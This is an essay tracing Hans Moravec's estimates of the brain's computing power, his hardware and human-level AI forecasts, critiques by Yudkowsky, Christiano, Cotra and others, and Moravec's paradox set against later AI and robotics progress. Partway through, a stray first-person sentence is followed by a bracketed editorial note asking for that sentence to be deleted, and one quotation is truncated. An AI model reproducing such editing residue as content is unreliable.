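# Hans Moravec on when machines will match the human brain and why they should succeed us

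## How Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and forecast when computers would match it

Hans Moravec (born 1948) is an Austrian-born Canadian roboticist who has spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University. From the 1970s onward he argued that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depended mainly on faster computers. He estimated how much computing a human brain does and projected the falling price of computers to forecast when a cheap machine could do as much. He published his forecasts in essays and in two books for general readers, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). In the same writings he explained why machines learned to reason before they learned to see and move, and he welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's heirs.

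Moravec's forecasts grew out of his work on a slow robot. As a doctoral student at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, he wrote programs to steer a vehicle with a television camera through cluttered terrain. The programs tracked objects from one image to the next and judged their distance from how far they shifted as the vehicle moved. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) reported that each frame took several minutes of computing, although he had written the code to do only what the task required. Testing a single change could take hours. He could not try some improvements that he felt almost certain would work, such as taking pictures more often than every two feet, because a run would then have taken days or weeks.

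Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, the laboratory's founder, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recalls him jokingly putting the need at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec thought the field needed computers a million times faster.

### A gap of a million

Moravec wrote the essay in 1976 and revised it in 1978. He compared the brain with the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories, and arrived at the figure of a million in two ways.

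Moravec based one estimate on vision. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as an image of a million points. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation, such as picking out edges, to the whole image. He credited it with a thousand such operations per image, or 10,000 a second at ten images a second. A PDP-10 running tightly hand-written code needed at least 160 seconds for one operation, which made the visual cortex 1.6 million times as fast by this estimate. He divided this figure by ten because a general-purpose computer can skip the parts of a picture that don't matter.

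The other way ignored what the brain does and counted the states it can reach. Moravec defined the computing power of any device as

CP = log₂ N / t

where N is the number of states the device could move to next and t is the time the move takes. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and each able to change a thousand times a second, which gives 40 × 10¹² bits per second. For the PDP-10 he counted the instructions, registers and memory locations that a single one-microsecond step could involve. After corrections he got about 8.5 million bits per second. The quotient is closer to five million than to one, but Moravec was after orders of magnitude and called it about a million.

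Moravec pointed out that this second figure is less certain than it seems, because a general-purpose computer uses most of its hardware to stay general-purpose. If an engineer rewired the PDP-10's roughly 100,000 switching devices for one particular job, the same formula would give 10¹² bits per second, and the gap would shrink from a factor of a million to a factor of 40.

Moravec argued that sufficiently fast computers would make machine intelligence achievable. Intelligence had evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals, under tight constraints, so he thought it could not be terribly hard to design. He also compared AI to flight. Early designers with weak engines had to get the aerodynamics nearly perfect, but "with enough power anything will fly", and refinement can come afterwards. He thought researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the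 machines to run them.

He expected those machines soon. The price of a transistor had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. He predicted that it would fall a hundredfold over the next five years, as cheap processors went into cars and washing machines, and another tenfold in the five years after that. A small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them. In ten years the same money would buy the equivalent of a million, which he proposed to wire together through a switching network.

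The essay put the cost of the hardware at $1 million, but Moravec later remembered a larger sum. In the preface to *Robot*, Moravec (1998) described the version printed in the science fiction magazine *Analog* as an implausible call to invest billions of dollars, and in 2004 he spoke of a few billion and an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. The larger sum may have come from the price of a million small computers, which would have cost $1 billion in 1978.

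### From the retina to the whole brain

For *Mind Children* Moravec looked for a piece of the nervous system whose job a program could already do. He picked the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion before passing the results down the optic nerve. Programs for robot vision did much the same. Joe Carlsmith, who worked through the calculation in a report on brain computation for the funder Coefficient Giving, sets it out as a product:

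1,000,000 nerve fibres × 100 calculations per detection × 10 detections per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power at 10¹³ operations per second, equal to that of ten thousand Cray 2s. The Cray 2 was one of the leading supercomputers of the 1980s.

The source of the factor of 10,000 is less obvious. Moravec recalled in 2004 that he had scaled up by counting neurons. But in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would put the brain at 10¹² calculations per second. A ratio of 10,000 would require a brain of a trillion neurons. In *Brain limits*, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle ran a similar calculation and got ratios from 100 to 10,000, which puts Moravec's factor at the very top of the range.

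A remark on page 59 of *Mind Children* suggests a better explanation. Moravec wrote that the retina's neurons "are smaller and more tightly packed than average", which is a reason to assign more computing power to an ordinary brain neuron than to a retinal one. Carlsmith accordingly takes him to have scaled by mass and volume. On Moravec's figures, volume alone gives a ratio of 100,000, and his 1988 factor of 10,000 is the geometric mean of that and the ratio of neuron counts. He probably chose the factor as a compromise between the two ratios and later remembered his reasoning as simpler than it was.

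In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) kept the retina calculation but scaled it up to the whole brain by volume alone. He now gave his figures in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, his usual unit from then on. (The PDP-10 ran at a little under 1 MIPS.) He put the retina at 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large, so he put it at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. This is ten times his 1988 estimate, and the whole increase comes from the change of scaling rule.

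In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina and the rest of the brain differ too much in structure to be compared by volume, and preferred neuron counts. His own rough estimate, based on signals passing between groups of cortical cells, was a hundred times higher than Moravec's. Moravec replied that two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should have maximized computation per unit of volume. He had by then lost interest in counting neural switching, the method he had used in the 1970s, writing that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". He granted that the retina is atypical and that the error could run in either direction. The retina may compute more densely than the rest of the brain because vision is so important, or less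 densely because it has to be thin and transparent.

I would add that the ratio of 100,000 is itself shaky, if a first person were allowed here.

[Correction: please delete the one-sentence paragraph above, which slipped into the first person. The text continues here.]

The ratio of 100,000 is uncertain. Moravec took the retina to weigh about 0.02 grams. Coefficient Giving's report cites a different estimate, 0.4 grams, which would lower the ratio to about 4,000 and the estimate for the brain to roughly 4 million MIPS. Other evidence suggests a higher figure. The retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changing light and suppresses vision while the eye jumps, and Moravec's calculation includes none of these. Carlsmith took two neural networks that predict the signals of retinal cells and calculated that scaling them up to a whole retina would require 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second.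 He treats this as weak evidence, since the networks may be far larger than the job requires and predicting each cell's signals is a different task from finding edges.

Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together, not for a simulation of each neuron. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it comes to 1,000 instructions a second for each, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

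Moravec used chess to check the estimate. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers spent about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or 1/30 of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess, and concluded that the match supported the estimate. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency and a much smaller fraction would have sounded just as plausible for a game that evolution did not prepare people to play. With the heavier retina, the brain estimate would be lower, and Deep Blue would have reached three quarters of it.

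### When $1,000 buys a brain

Supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars could already reach a few million MIPS in 1998. Moravec doubted that anyone would devote one to imitating a person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their computers cost about $1,000, so he tracked computers at that price.

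Moravec plotted the computing power per dollar of 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. It rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. It doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Engineers were warning, as they had in the 1970s, that miniaturization was near its end. He answered that the industry had overcome the earlier limits with techniques already in its laboratories, and would do so again.

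The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) put a 1997 personal computer at just over 100 MIPS, a millionth of the power he thought was needed to match the brain. Closing that gap would take about 20 doublings. Computers would match the brain in 2017 if their power doubled every year, in 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2037 if it doubled every two years. His own forecast of the 2020s therefore allowed for some slowdown.

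In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, a reader's report for Harvard University Press, McCarthy (1986) recommended publishing the book and found its extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". But he disagreed with Moravec about what faster computers would make possible.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI did not improve to match, which seems to count against Moravec's view. He replied that AI researchers never got the faster machines, because their budgets per computer fell as quickly as prices did. They used $10 million machines in the 1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Each machine delivered about 1 MIPS, which on Moravec's scale is the brainpower of an insect.

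After 1990 the budgets could not fall any further, and the power available to a single AI program began to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs started to read print, transcribe speech and drive cars across the country. According to Moravec, 1 MIPS was enough for a robot to follow a white line by sight, 10 MIPS to track a patch of grey, and 100 MIPS to follow a road.

The economist Robin Hanson raised two objections to this argument. First, if computer speed sets the pace of progress, a funder should dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Second, many researchers had avoided the fields where progress had tracked computer speed, such as chess and speech recognition, because those fields were limited by speed. They had instead chosen fields where they thought the limit was a lack of knowledge.

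Moravec had a good answer on supercomputers. He had tried one of the few parallel machines that AI laboratories received, a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, twice the speed of the workstation on his desk. He also built a small model. In it, 1,000 researchers on ordinary workstations get the hardware for full AI in year 20. Ten researchers on supercomputers get it in year 14 but cannot do enough trial and error to use it. This is a large concession, because progress in the model now depends on the number of experiments as well as on speed. On Hanson's other point he mostly restated his position. He wrote that unconscious skill needs both enormous speed and enormous stored knowledge, and that "under current circumstances" speed was the limiting factor.

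### The forecasts

Moravec often moved between the date when the hardware would exist and the date when a machine would think like a person, and his recollections make the two harder to tell apart. For example, in *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that enough computing power would be available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and "in a $1 ...". In 2004 he remembered a less bold forecast, of enough power in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, and the preface to *Robot* gives the same price. The publisher's description of *Mind Children* forecasts machines that could perceive and act as well as reason "within forty years".

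In 1998 Moravec made several forecasts. He expected home computers to have the hardware to match the brain before 2030. In the preface to *Robot*, he predicted humanlike competence in forty years, after four generations of robots, about a decade apart, with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. *Rise of the Robots*, his 1999 article in *Scientific American*, predicted that the first generation, as big as people, would arrive by 2010. In the paper on computer hardware, he gave machines another half century to overtake people at everything, but in a reply to one of its readers he mentioned working "towards AI around 2020". He thought his timetable was probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run.

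| Year made | Compute required | Price of machine | Date for the hardware | Date for human-level machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–78 | A million PDP-10s, about 1 million MIPS | $1 million (billions, as he later recalled) | In ten years, so 1986–88 | "Perhaps by the next decade" |
| Late 1970s, as later recalled | Not restated | Multimillion-dollar supercomputer | In about twenty years, so around 2000 | The same |
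| 1988, *Mind Children* | 10 million MIPS | $10 million; $1,000 ($10,000, as he later recalled) | Before 2010; by 2030 | Within forty years, so by about 2028 |
| 1998, paper on computer hardware | 100 million MIPS | $1,000 | The 2020s, "before 2030" | Within half a century, so by about 2048 |
| 1998, preface to *Robot* | 100 million MIPS | $1,000 | About 2030, as later recalled | In forty years, so about 2038 |

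## Does computing power tell us when human-level AI will arrive?

Moravec's hardware forecasts have mostly held up, and some came true early. In *Mind Children*, he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010. He noted in 2004 that Virginia Tech had already reached that speed by connecting 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers for about $6 million.

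In the book, Moravec also expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach that speed by 2030. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card that went on sale in 2017 for $699, peaks at about 1.1 × 10¹³ operations a second. In 1998 he set a target ten times higher, 10¹⁴, for the 2020s, and $1,000 does not quite buy that yet. Nvidia's RTX 5080, launched in January 2025 at $999, peaks at about 5.6 × 10¹³, a little over half the target, though it passes 10¹⁴ in the less precise arithmetic that AI programs often use. Going from the 10⁸ instructions a second of a 1997 PC to the RTX 5080's peak took 19 doublings in about 27 years, or one every 17 months. Moravec arrived at 2027 by assuming a doubling every 18 months.

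These comparisons mix two units. Moravec counted instructions, which are the single steps a processor takes, such as fetching a number, comparing two numbers or jumping to another part of the program. Makers of graphics chips count floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part, and they quote the rate a chip reaches when all its arithmetic circuits are busy. One instruction on such a chip can set off dozens of these operations, while a program that mostly compares and jumps performs almost none. The comparison is reasonable for Moravec's retina, because edge detection applies the same arithmetic to every point of an image, but it overstates the chip's speed on a program that branches as much as a chess search does.

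Memory has lagged far behind speed. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and concluded that speed was the bottleneck. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, or one byte for every 3,500 operations per second. This $1,000 card can calculate about half as fast as Moravec estimated the human brain does, but it doesn't have enough memory to hold a large AI model.

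AI companies did not wait for the $1,000 machine. They built data centres that serve millions of customers at once, spreading the cost of expensive computers in a way Moravec's economic argument did not allow for. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### What *Mind Children* predicted

In 1988, Moravec estimated the computing speed of the human brain. Computers that fast have existed for more than twenty years, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Whether this means he was wrong depends on exactly what he predicted.

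Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, treats Moravec's forecast as an early failure of a method that he says never works. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he says that Moravec predicted strong AI for about 2010. He argues that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can't infer much about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He compares this to energy use: the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

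The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered in the comments that Yudkowsky had probably misread the book. The only 2010 date he could find was Moravec's hardware forecast of when a supercomputer would be fast enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pointed to a heading on page 68, "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means about 2028. Two pages later Moravec describes a robot that will work alongside people "in half a century", reasoning far better than they do and perceiving and moving about as well.

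Yudkowsky's reading is wrong on this evidence. Moravec gives 2010 as the date for hardware at a price he thought few would pay, and he puts human-level machines decades later. The heading may mean something else, since Kokotajlo took it to refer to computing power on a personal computer, but that reading would weaken the case that the book predicts human-level AI early.

A stronger objection is that if computer speed determines when AI arrives, it should arrive soon after the first computer is fast enough, whoever owns that computer. Moravec would reply that researchers need such machines on their desks for years of trial and error. The writer Gwern Branwen defended him along these lines, calling cheap computing a prerequisite that lets research begin. I think this is a fair defence of the book, but it makes the forecast much harder to test because nobody knows how many years to allow.

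Yudkowsky answered that ten years passed between the 1988 and 1998 estimates, and that Moravec may have been revising a wrong argument as its first date came to look less likely. An interviewer had raised much the same suspicion in Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), asking why human-level robots were still forty years away ten years after Moravec had first said forty, and whether AI would turn out like fusion power. Moravec did not dispute that his book had said forty years.

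Moravec answered the comparison with fusion power by urging "patience" and saying that fusion now seemed only ten years away, which proved wrong. His better argument was that nobody had seen small-scale fusion in nature, whereas every person is proof that a few kilograms of matter can be intelligent. In fifty years, machines had gone from simpler than bacteria to nearly the level of the lowest vertebrates, which he reckoned was ten million times faster than evolution. He had raised his estimate of the computing needed, but computers were also improving faster, so he moved the date for sufficient hardware from 2030 to about 2025. He attributed his slow timetable for the robots to having become conservative in his old age, and thought that "vigorous young developers" might need less than thirty years in all.

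Moravec's own forecasts slightly undercut his thesis. Between the two books, he brought his date for the hardware forward by five years but pushed his date for humanlike robots back by ten. The delay therefore came from the time he allowed for development, which the price of computers does not determine.

### From running a brain to training one

Bostrom used Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as a lower bound. For an upper bound of 10¹⁷, he assumed that a program would have to simulate every neuron separately. He also saw a problem with the lower figure, which requires programmers to replace groups of a thousand neurons with something simpler. They might learn how to do that only after building a human-level AI that simulates each neuron.

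He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ as early as 2004, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. He was about right on both, since IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower mark in 2005 and the American supercomputer Summit passed the higher one in 2018. His predictions about software were less accurate. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough by 2012 for programmers to copy them. He doubted that backpropagation, which trains an artificial neural network by tracing its errors back through its connections and adjusting them, would work for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. In 2012 researchers used backpropagation on two graphics cards to win an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and developers have since used it to train large language models. The method was decades old, and much of the change was in the available computing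 power and data, as Moravec would have expected.

Errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power change these forecasts relatively little. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, which moves the date by 3.3 years if computers double in power every year and by 6.6 years if they double every two years. Even Sandberg's estimate, a hundred times Moravec's, would add only 7 to 13 years. The uncertainty is much greater for emulating a brain in biological detail. Estimates reported in 2025 ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, a gap of 50 doublings, or 50 to 100 years.

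Carlsmith's 2020 report estimated that matching what the brain does takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains one way to reach a middle figure of 10¹⁵: the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on about one signal a second, counted as one operation. Moravec's figure is a tenth of that, well within Carlsmith's range.

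Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, made a bigger change to the method in 2020. She asked when someone could afford to train a brain-sized neural network, instead of when a computer could run one. She assumed that a machine would need ten times the brain's computing, or 10¹⁶ operations a second, and estimated the computing needed for training from how it had grown with size in earlier networks. She got 10³⁰ operations if the network must act for minutes before its performance can be judged, 10³³ if it must act for hours and 10³⁶ if it must act for years.

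She added three biological anchors for training. The first was the computing a brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations. The second was all the computing done by the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries, about 10⁴¹. The third treated the genome as the thing to be trained and came to 10³³. She then projected falling hardware prices, better algorithms and rising budgets, and weighted the six results. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's, was 2052. In 2022 she brought it forward to about 2040.

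Moravec's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second also gives a lifetime total of about 10²³ operations over thirty years (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds). AI developers first used more than this to train a model in 2020. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

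| Quantity | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Thirty years of a brain at Moravec's 10¹⁴ a second | 10²³ |
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10²⁴ |
| Training GPT-4 (2023), by outside estimates | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Training most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's neural network anchors | 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ |

Training GPT-3 took three times as much computing as a human brain does in thirty years by Moravec's estimate, and GPT-3 was nowhere near human level. So a lifetime's worth of computing was not enough with the methods of 2020. Cotra had given this lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. One reason to doubt it is that evolution has already shaped the structure of a newborn's brain.

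Moravec's figure was for running a mind, however, and it looks more accurate when compared with the computing power needed to run today's models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, for each word or part of a word they produce. Each parameter requires about two operations, so a model writing 100 such pieces a second would perform 9 × 10¹³ operations a second, very close to Moravec's 10¹⁴. The closeness is partly luck, since the parameter count is an outsider's guess and a slower writing speed would lower the total. Moravec also anticipated in 1998 that training would take more computing power than running. He expected large factory computers to do the training and smaller machines to receive copies of the result.

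### Hardware or ideas

Moravec wrote in 1998 that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". Kaplan seems to contradict this, because he attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from his data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The later models gained from reinforcement learning, a second stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This stage also uses computing power, so the example does not show how much of the gain came from better algorithms.

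Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and then fitted

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its algorithms. They estimated k, the return on extra compute, from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share the same training recipe. On their central estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have delivered about 0.3 of that.

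Yudkowsky's side can cite this as strong support. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, we cannot use a fixed threshold taken from the brain to predict when that ability will arrive. Cotra had assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years, and so fall by a factor of four to eight between 2020 and 2026. At the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would fall by a factor of about 47,000 over those six years. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would then be equivalent to one of about 5 × 10³⁰ with the methods of 2020, which exceeds the lowest of Cotra's neural network anchors.

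Moravec's side can reply that nearly half of the yearly gain still came from more compute, and that the sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Over six years, that range would make the same training run equivalent to anywhere from 10²⁶ to more than 10³⁶ operations in 2020 terms. The estimate also counts some gains from better data as gains from algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it 44 times as efficient in six years, or a little under twofold a year, although the leading models used millions of times more training compute than the ones tested.

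Chess shows why it is hard to settle the argument by dividing the credit between hardware and software. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a modern program. Someone with modern software could have won that championship for about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on computing, and someone with modern hardware for less than a thousandth. Hardware therefore looks more important for reaching the 1995 standard, but software looks far more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs gain so little from extra speed.

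Some ideas also help much more on fast computers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer made training about 6 times as efficient as the design it replaced at 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. The researchers extrapolated to a gain of 91 times at the scale its inventors used when they introduced it in 2017. Moravec's 1997 PC would have needed more than three months to perform 10¹⁵ operations. Someone who had thought of the transformer then would have waited months to see only a modest gain, and might well have dropped the idea.

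This supports a weaker version of Moravec's thesis, in which computing power limits which ideas researchers can discover and put to use. A forecaster can use it to estimate roughly which decades to watch, but not the year. Kaplan's view is compatible with this version, since he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling the labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, because the extra researchers have to share the same machines for their experiments. Moravec ran into the same limit with his robot at Stanford.

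## Why machines learned to reason before they could handle everyday objects

By 1979, Moravec's Stanford robot could reach its destination three times out of four but needed five hours to travel 90 feet, according to the journalist Charles Platt in *Superhumanism*. Computers were meanwhile doing well at things people find hard. In his 1978 essay, Moravec mentioned a chess program that had won the Minnesota Open the year before and an MIT system that in many ways did calculus better than most people experienced in it. He wrote that computers had been most disappointing at what people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning.

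Ten years later, *Mind Children* stated this in the form now known as Moravec's paradox. Computers could fairly easily match an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but it was "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks, two other AI researchers, made similar observations in the 1980s. The well-known sentence doesn't mention common sense, which makes it seem as if all reasoning is easy for computers, something the 1978 essay didn't suggest.

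### Old skills and new ones

Moravec explained the pattern by the age of the skills. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw or moved badly tended to die young, so evolution organized large parts of the brain into efficient circuits for seeing and moving. People and most animals have these circuits, so nobody counts crossing a room as an achievement. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it. People reason slowly and badly, using circuits that evolved for other jobs. Reasoning therefore seems harder than it is, and a machine can match people at it with little computing power.

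Arithmetic is Moravec's clearest example. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he estimated that a person doing sums uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. The same brain rewired as 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would have outperformed early computers a millionfold. In his 1991 essay, Moravec described William Shanks, who spent several years calculating pi to 707 digits by hand and got every digit after the 527th wrong.

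He thought much the same was true of proving theorems. Moravec noted in his paper on computer hardware that in 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, executing about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions. By his estimate, a human brain does that much computing in a second and a half.

But EQP worked from a handful of axioms, and nothing else mattered to the answer. Moravec knew that such programs did badly elsewhere, and wrote that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no idea what a bicycle or a disease was. *Mind Children* also describes human reasoning as effective only because much older, unconscious knowledge of the world supports it. If so, programs that reason with little computing power should stay narrow until machines acquire that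 knowledge too, which Moravec expected to happen through robotics.

### The flood and the four generations

In the 1998 paper, Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and growing computer power as a flood. Arithmetic and rote memorization were in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The water had started to cover the lowlands fifty years earlier and had reached the foothills. He expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years.

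In *Robot*, Moravec forecast four generations of general-purpose robots that would take machines up to those peaks. Case (2000) explains in *Progress in Robotics*, a review of the book, that each generation repeats about 100 million years of vertebrate brain evolution in about a decade. The table combines the dates Moravec gave Platt with the computing power figures he published in 2000.

| Generation | Date | Computing power | Animal | New ability |
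|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | 5,000 MIPS | Lizard | Runs programs for almost any simple chore |
| Second | 2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learns from success and failure |
| Third | 2030 | 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Rehearses a task in simulation before doing it |
| Fourth | About 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Human | Abstracts and generalizes |

Moravec's example was a robot that bangs its elbow on a cabinet while chopping beef. A first-generation robot would keep banging it until its owner moved the work elsewhere or the manufacturer fixed the software. A second-generation robot would gradually switch to its other hand, and a third-generation robot would have hit the cabinet only in simulation. A fourth-generation robot would add a reasoning program. Reasoning programs already existed, but their symbols meant nothing without a person to interpret them. The robot's simulation of its surroundings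 would connect those symbols to real objects.

Moravec's predicted dates were already shifting when he published them. In 1991 he expected the first generation between 2000 and 2010, on computers of about 1,000 MIPS. In the slides for an October 2000 talk (Moravec, 2000, in *Robots*), he predicted it for 2020, with tens of thousands of MIPS, although in an article that December he still wrote "perhaps by 2010".

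Moravec's forecasts for simpler machines were more accurate. In his slides, he predicted that by 2010 a robot vacuum cleaner would map a home, recharge itself and empty its own dust. Neato began selling one that mapped rooms with a laser in 2010, and iRobot added automatic emptying in 2018. But the robot he predicted would do almost any simple chore is about sixteen years late, and lack of computing power can't be the reason. A $999 graphics card from 2025 has a peak speed about 11,000 times what he allowed for a lizard-level robot and 11 times what he allowed for a monkey-level one.

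### Theorems, taxis and shirts

Progress in mathematics has largely matched Moravec's picture of the flood. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, which solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

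The amount of computation is harder to reconcile with Moravec's explanation. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours did as much work as one agent would in a century, while EQP needed five weeks on a computer slower than a 1997 PC. Some reasoning takes machines little computation, as he said, but solving the hardest problems has so far taken a great deal.

Driving took much longer to go from demonstration to service. *Rise of the Robots* recounts that in 1995 a Carnegie Mellon vehicle crossed the United States, steering itself more than 95% of the way with a 25-MIPS laptop. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so the last 5% took about 25 years. Its cars now give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis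 crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). The cars still have trouble with unusual situations. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

Household robots are only beginning to handle laundry. In *ALOHA Unleashed*, Zhao, Tompson, Driess and colleagues (2024) had people steer a pair of robot arms through 26,000 demonstrations of five tasks, including about 8,700 of putting a shirt on a hanger. A neural network trained on the demonstrations then hung up a neatly placed shirt in 15 of 20 attempts and a crumpled one in 14 of 20. In *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence also had robots practise and learn from their mistakes, and the resulting robots folded laundry in real homes. Practice more than doubled the rate at which they completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures.

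In the demonstrations, people did these chores with the same robot arms and grippers that the network later used, so the arms and grippers don't explain the delay. Moravec had said in 1999 that the robot's body was not the obstacle.

### What does not fit

Machines gained two of the abilities Moravec thought hardest for them before they could do housework reliably. One was recognizing objects in pictures, which improved greatly from 2012. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as people until the 2010s. This delay fits the paradox. But machine vision has since advanced faster than machine movement, while Moravec's explanation groups seeing and moving together as products of the same long evolution.

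The other was conversation. Moravec put social interaction on the peaks, next to hand-eye coordination. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and a program, and then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, they picked it 73% of the time. Five minutes of typing covers only a small part of social life, without faces, voices or long acquaintance. Even so, Moravec's landscape turned out to be wrong in placing fluent conversation near the top, at about the same height as folding shirts.

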